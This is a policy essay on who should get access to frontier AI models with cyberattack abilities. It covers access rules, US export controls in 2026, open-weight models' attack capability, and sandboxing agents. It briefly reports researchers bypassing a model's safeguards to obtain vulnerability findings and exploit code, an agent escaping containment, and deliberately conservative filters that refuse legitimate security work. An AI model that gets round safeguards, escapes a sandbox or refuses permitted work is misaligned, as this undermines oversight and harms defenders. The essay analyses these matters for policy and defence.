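Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* argued in June that security companies now compete on access to AI models as well as on talent, data and infrastructure. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. If two firms sell penetration tests to hospitals, and only one has a model that finds in a night what the other's staff need a week to find, hospitals will probably hire the firm with the model even if the other has better testers.

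The AI companies also have a commercial interest in who gets access. They charge for the models, and Anthropic sells its own scanning product, so a security company that applies for access may be applying to a competitor.

Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative, so its filters would turn away some legitimate security work. This explains why Anthropic restricts the model, but not why one competitor gets access and another doesn't. OpenAI answers this more directly, saying it prefers objective criteria to deciding centrally who may defend themselves. Both companies have since published more of their rules, but neither explains how it weighs the evidence in a difficult case.

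Aspen Digital, a policy programme of the Aspen Institute, published a proposal for public rules by four employees of Comcast, an American internet provider. They want an open debate to settle five matters:

- which organisations are eligible
- what those organisations must do in return
- in what order access spreads
- who coordinates the process
- who sets and enforces the terms

Eligibility would depend on how much damage an attack on the organisation could do, or on whether its technology was likely to reveal important flaws. Comcast would presumably qualify. Participants would be asked to handle the model securely and test in a structured way, but they wouldn't have to prove that any particular operator can do so.

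The Comcast employees compare their proposal to coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which researchers report a flaw privately and give the software's maker time to fix it before they publish. Before these customs developed, companies often treated researchers as attackers. The comparison supports publishing the rules, but it is less helpful for deciding who is eligible. Anyone may look for a flaw, and disclosure rules govern what they do after finding one, whereas an access rule determines who can use the best tool for looking.

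### Differential access and accredited experts

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, wants access rules to help defenders as well as keep attackers out. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, defines "differential access" as shaping who can use models with hacking abilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers.

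Under the institute's scheme, an AI company first measures what a model can do. It promotes the least dangerous abilities widely, releases riskier ones in tiers, and gives the most dangerous only to a few selected defenders. It then rates defenders on criticality (how much others depend on them) and maturity (how secure they are and how well they could use the model, including whether they have suitable staff).

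| Defender | Criticality | Maturity | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of a major operating system | High | High | First priority |
| Water utility | High | Low | First priority, with help |
| Skilled independent researcher | Low | High | Second priority |
| Bakery | Low | Low | Ordinary model with filters |

The institute also suggests that an independent body, rather than the AI company, could accredit individuals as qualified cyber experts. Such a body might know more about security skills, and it would avoid a conflict of interest when an applicant competes with the AI company. This is close to a competence condition, though the institute presents it as one option and doesn't specify an exam.

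Accreditation would help answer the charge of favoritism, as long as established security firms didn't control the accrediting body. It would not by itself improve the test, because an independent body could still rely on the existing hacking exams.

The institute suggests having someone else operate the model for organisations like the water utility. A security company, or in the most restrictive version the AI developer or a government, would attack the utility's systems with permission and hand over the findings. One expert team could then serve hundreds of utilities that have no expert of their own. This would spare inexperienced defenders much of the harm of a competence condition, although somebody would have to pay for the service.

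Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt warn that access alone doesn't protect anyone. Hospitals and utilities run around the clock, so they often can't stop their systems to install a fix. Mythos also costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models. A utility that couldn't afford Mythos or act on its findings would lose little by failing a skills test.

### The American government's decisions

The US government changed who could use Anthropic's models several times in one month:

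| Date in 2026 | Decision |
|---|---|
| 2 June | An executive order tells agencies to design voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence before any foreign person can use either model |
| 26 June | The department exempts "certain trusted partners" from the requirement for Mythos 5 |
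| 30 June | The government lifts the controls, and Fable 5 returns the next day |

In the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump refuses to burden AI companies with too much regulation. Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to create a licensing requirement for AI models. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed such a requirement under export law.

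The US government apparently ordered the suspension of access to Fable 5 because of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past the model's safeguards and had it identify several vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that a narrow bypass shouldn't lead to the recall of a model with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic later tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but other researchers with the report could check it.

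The order applied only to foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. When a provider can't check who a rule covers, the rule may exclude far more people than it was meant to. If a government suddenly required operators to be competent, providers would find that even harder to check than nationality, which is at least recorded in a passport.

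The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department advised companies that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

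The testing framework followed in early August. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House completed it by the deadline. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency had to create a secret benchmark and set the score at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Participating developers let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners".

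The order gives no criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST, the government's standards agency, publish criteria based on what an organisation does. It also objects that the head of the NSA both sets the standard for models and decides which models meet it.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not published the completed framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that the secrecy favours large AI companies, which had read the rules, over open-source developers, most of whom had not. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. It was unclear whether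 developers could share covered models with foreign governments.

The government had therefore influenced who got the strongest models without publishing a general rule for access. Its known decisions depended on nationality and on whether an organisation ran critical infrastructure. A skilled tester at a Canadian hospital lost access in June, while a trainee at an approved American power company could get it back within two weeks.

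### Whether attackers need the restricted models

Excluding defenders from a restricted model achieves little if criminals can do the same work with a downloaded one. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to eight months, and Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt put Chinese models three to seven months behind American ones. Neither estimate measures attack tasks specifically.

AISI estimated in February that the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. If that is right, and the gap between open and closed models is similar for attacks, an open model four to eight months behind would handle tasks about a third to a half as long. When the best closed model could manage a 12-hour task, the open model could manage tasks of about four to seven hours. Many real attacks require only shorter tasks. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and by the same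 estimates, open models should match it between July and December 2026.

On easier tasks, there may be no gap between the restricted models and others. Anthropic found that models including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. But these vulnerabilities were simple, so the result is little evidence of how the models compare on the hardest attacks, for which the restricted models matter most.

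Attackers can also make up for a weaker model with better software around it. Singer and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, tested models on ten simulated networks where an attack had to pass through several machines. The models mostly failed when they had to write every command themselves. The researchers then let the models choose general steps, such as scanning the network or infecting a machine, and added a program that turned each step into exact commands. Small models with this program fully succeeded on five of the ten networks, while larger models without it fully succeeded on none.

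Simpler changes can help too. Turtayev and colleagues scored 95% on a set of hacking exercises where earlier attempts had reached 72% at most, mainly by improving the prompts and giving the model standard tools. Both experiments used much older models, and good software also helps the best closed models, so these gains don't necessarily close the gap. But one skilled person can write the software and let many beginners use it, as already happens with ARTEX.

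Attackers can easily switch to other models, which weakens the case for a competence condition. But defenders can download the same models, as Hugging Face did, so the objection that the condition shuts them out is weaker too. A bank or hospital may have to get a Chinese model through a legal and security review first, though, while a criminal can use any model that works.

### What a temporary lead is worth

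Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that managing access gives defenders time to prepare, even though attackers will eventually get similar models. This is a good reply to the claim that restrictions are pointless because they don't last, but its strength depends on how defenders use the time.

Suppose a restricted model finds 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and six months later an open model can find the same ones. If maintainers have fixed 12% by then, as they had with Anthropic's reported findings by November, attackers can still find 880. If maintainers have fixed 80%, as they did with Cornelißen's smaller and more carefully checked set, 200 remain. The same delay prevents far more harm in the second case.

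A strict access rule can waste this time by keeping the model from defenders who would use it to prepare. The institute calls the danger an "offensive overhang," in which attackers acquire a new ability before defenders have had any practice with it.

How much a competence condition would add to this danger depends on the software. Maintainers of widely used programs such as curl already have more findings than they can handle, so excluding some less skilled people would do little harm. But nobody besides a hospital's own IT worker is likely to search its network for flaws, and if that worker fails the test, the flaws may remain until an attacker finds them. The premise is therefore most doubtful for people who want to test systems they own or run. They could damage those systems, but they are less likely to harm strangers if the agent can't leave the network.

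### Controlling the environment instead of the operator

Some security specialists think providers should worry more about what an agent can reach than about who gets it. At the bakery, a tester could run the agent in a sandbox that connects only to the bakery's website. The agent would get a login that can read orders but not delete them, and that stops working when the test ends. A separate machine would log every command so that the agent couldn't alter the record. It would also alert someone if the agent tried to connect elsewhere.

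These controls need careful design. The bakery and the dentist share a server, so a rule that allows connections to it would also let the agent reach the dentist's booking system. A rule that allows only the bakery's site would prevent that, but ten thousand requests in a minute could still crash the server for both businesses. A provider could build a rate limit into the agent. At five requests a second, the same test would take 33 minutes and would probably harm nobody.

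Controls on the target's side should help whether an attack comes from a skilled criminal, a beginner or another company's runaway test. After the July break-in, Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let a malicious dataset run code, replaced the exposed credentials and tightened the controls on its internal systems. It also changed its alerting so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

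Operator-side sandboxes and narrow permissions do much less against misuse, because an attacker who runs the agent on their own machine can leave them out. A provider can impose them only if it also runs the agent's environment. For the most dangerous models, the institute suggests allowing access only from secured terminals in controlled facilities, which would be impractical for most penetration testers.

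Logging by the provider helps against misuse, but it has drawbacks. Anthropic required customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards, and acknowledged that this had "real costs" for its relationship with them. A defender's logs may contain passwords, clients' data and unfixed vulnerabilities. Hugging Face was glad to keep such material on its own machines. If providers demand too much logging, careful defenders may move to open-weight models, where no provider can see what an agent is doing.

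A provider can test an agent's environment directly and repeatedly, which gives the environment an important advantage over the operator's skill as a safeguard against accidents. Before each job, an automatic check could try to reach a forbidden address from the agent's machine and refuse to start the job if the connection worked. This would probably have caught Anthropic's mistake but not the escape at OpenAI, so someone still has to watch the logs and be able to stop the run. An exam the operator took a year earlier can't show whether today's sandbox has a hole. To prevent accidents, a provider would probably do better to trust a beginner inside a boundary it has just tested than an expert without one.
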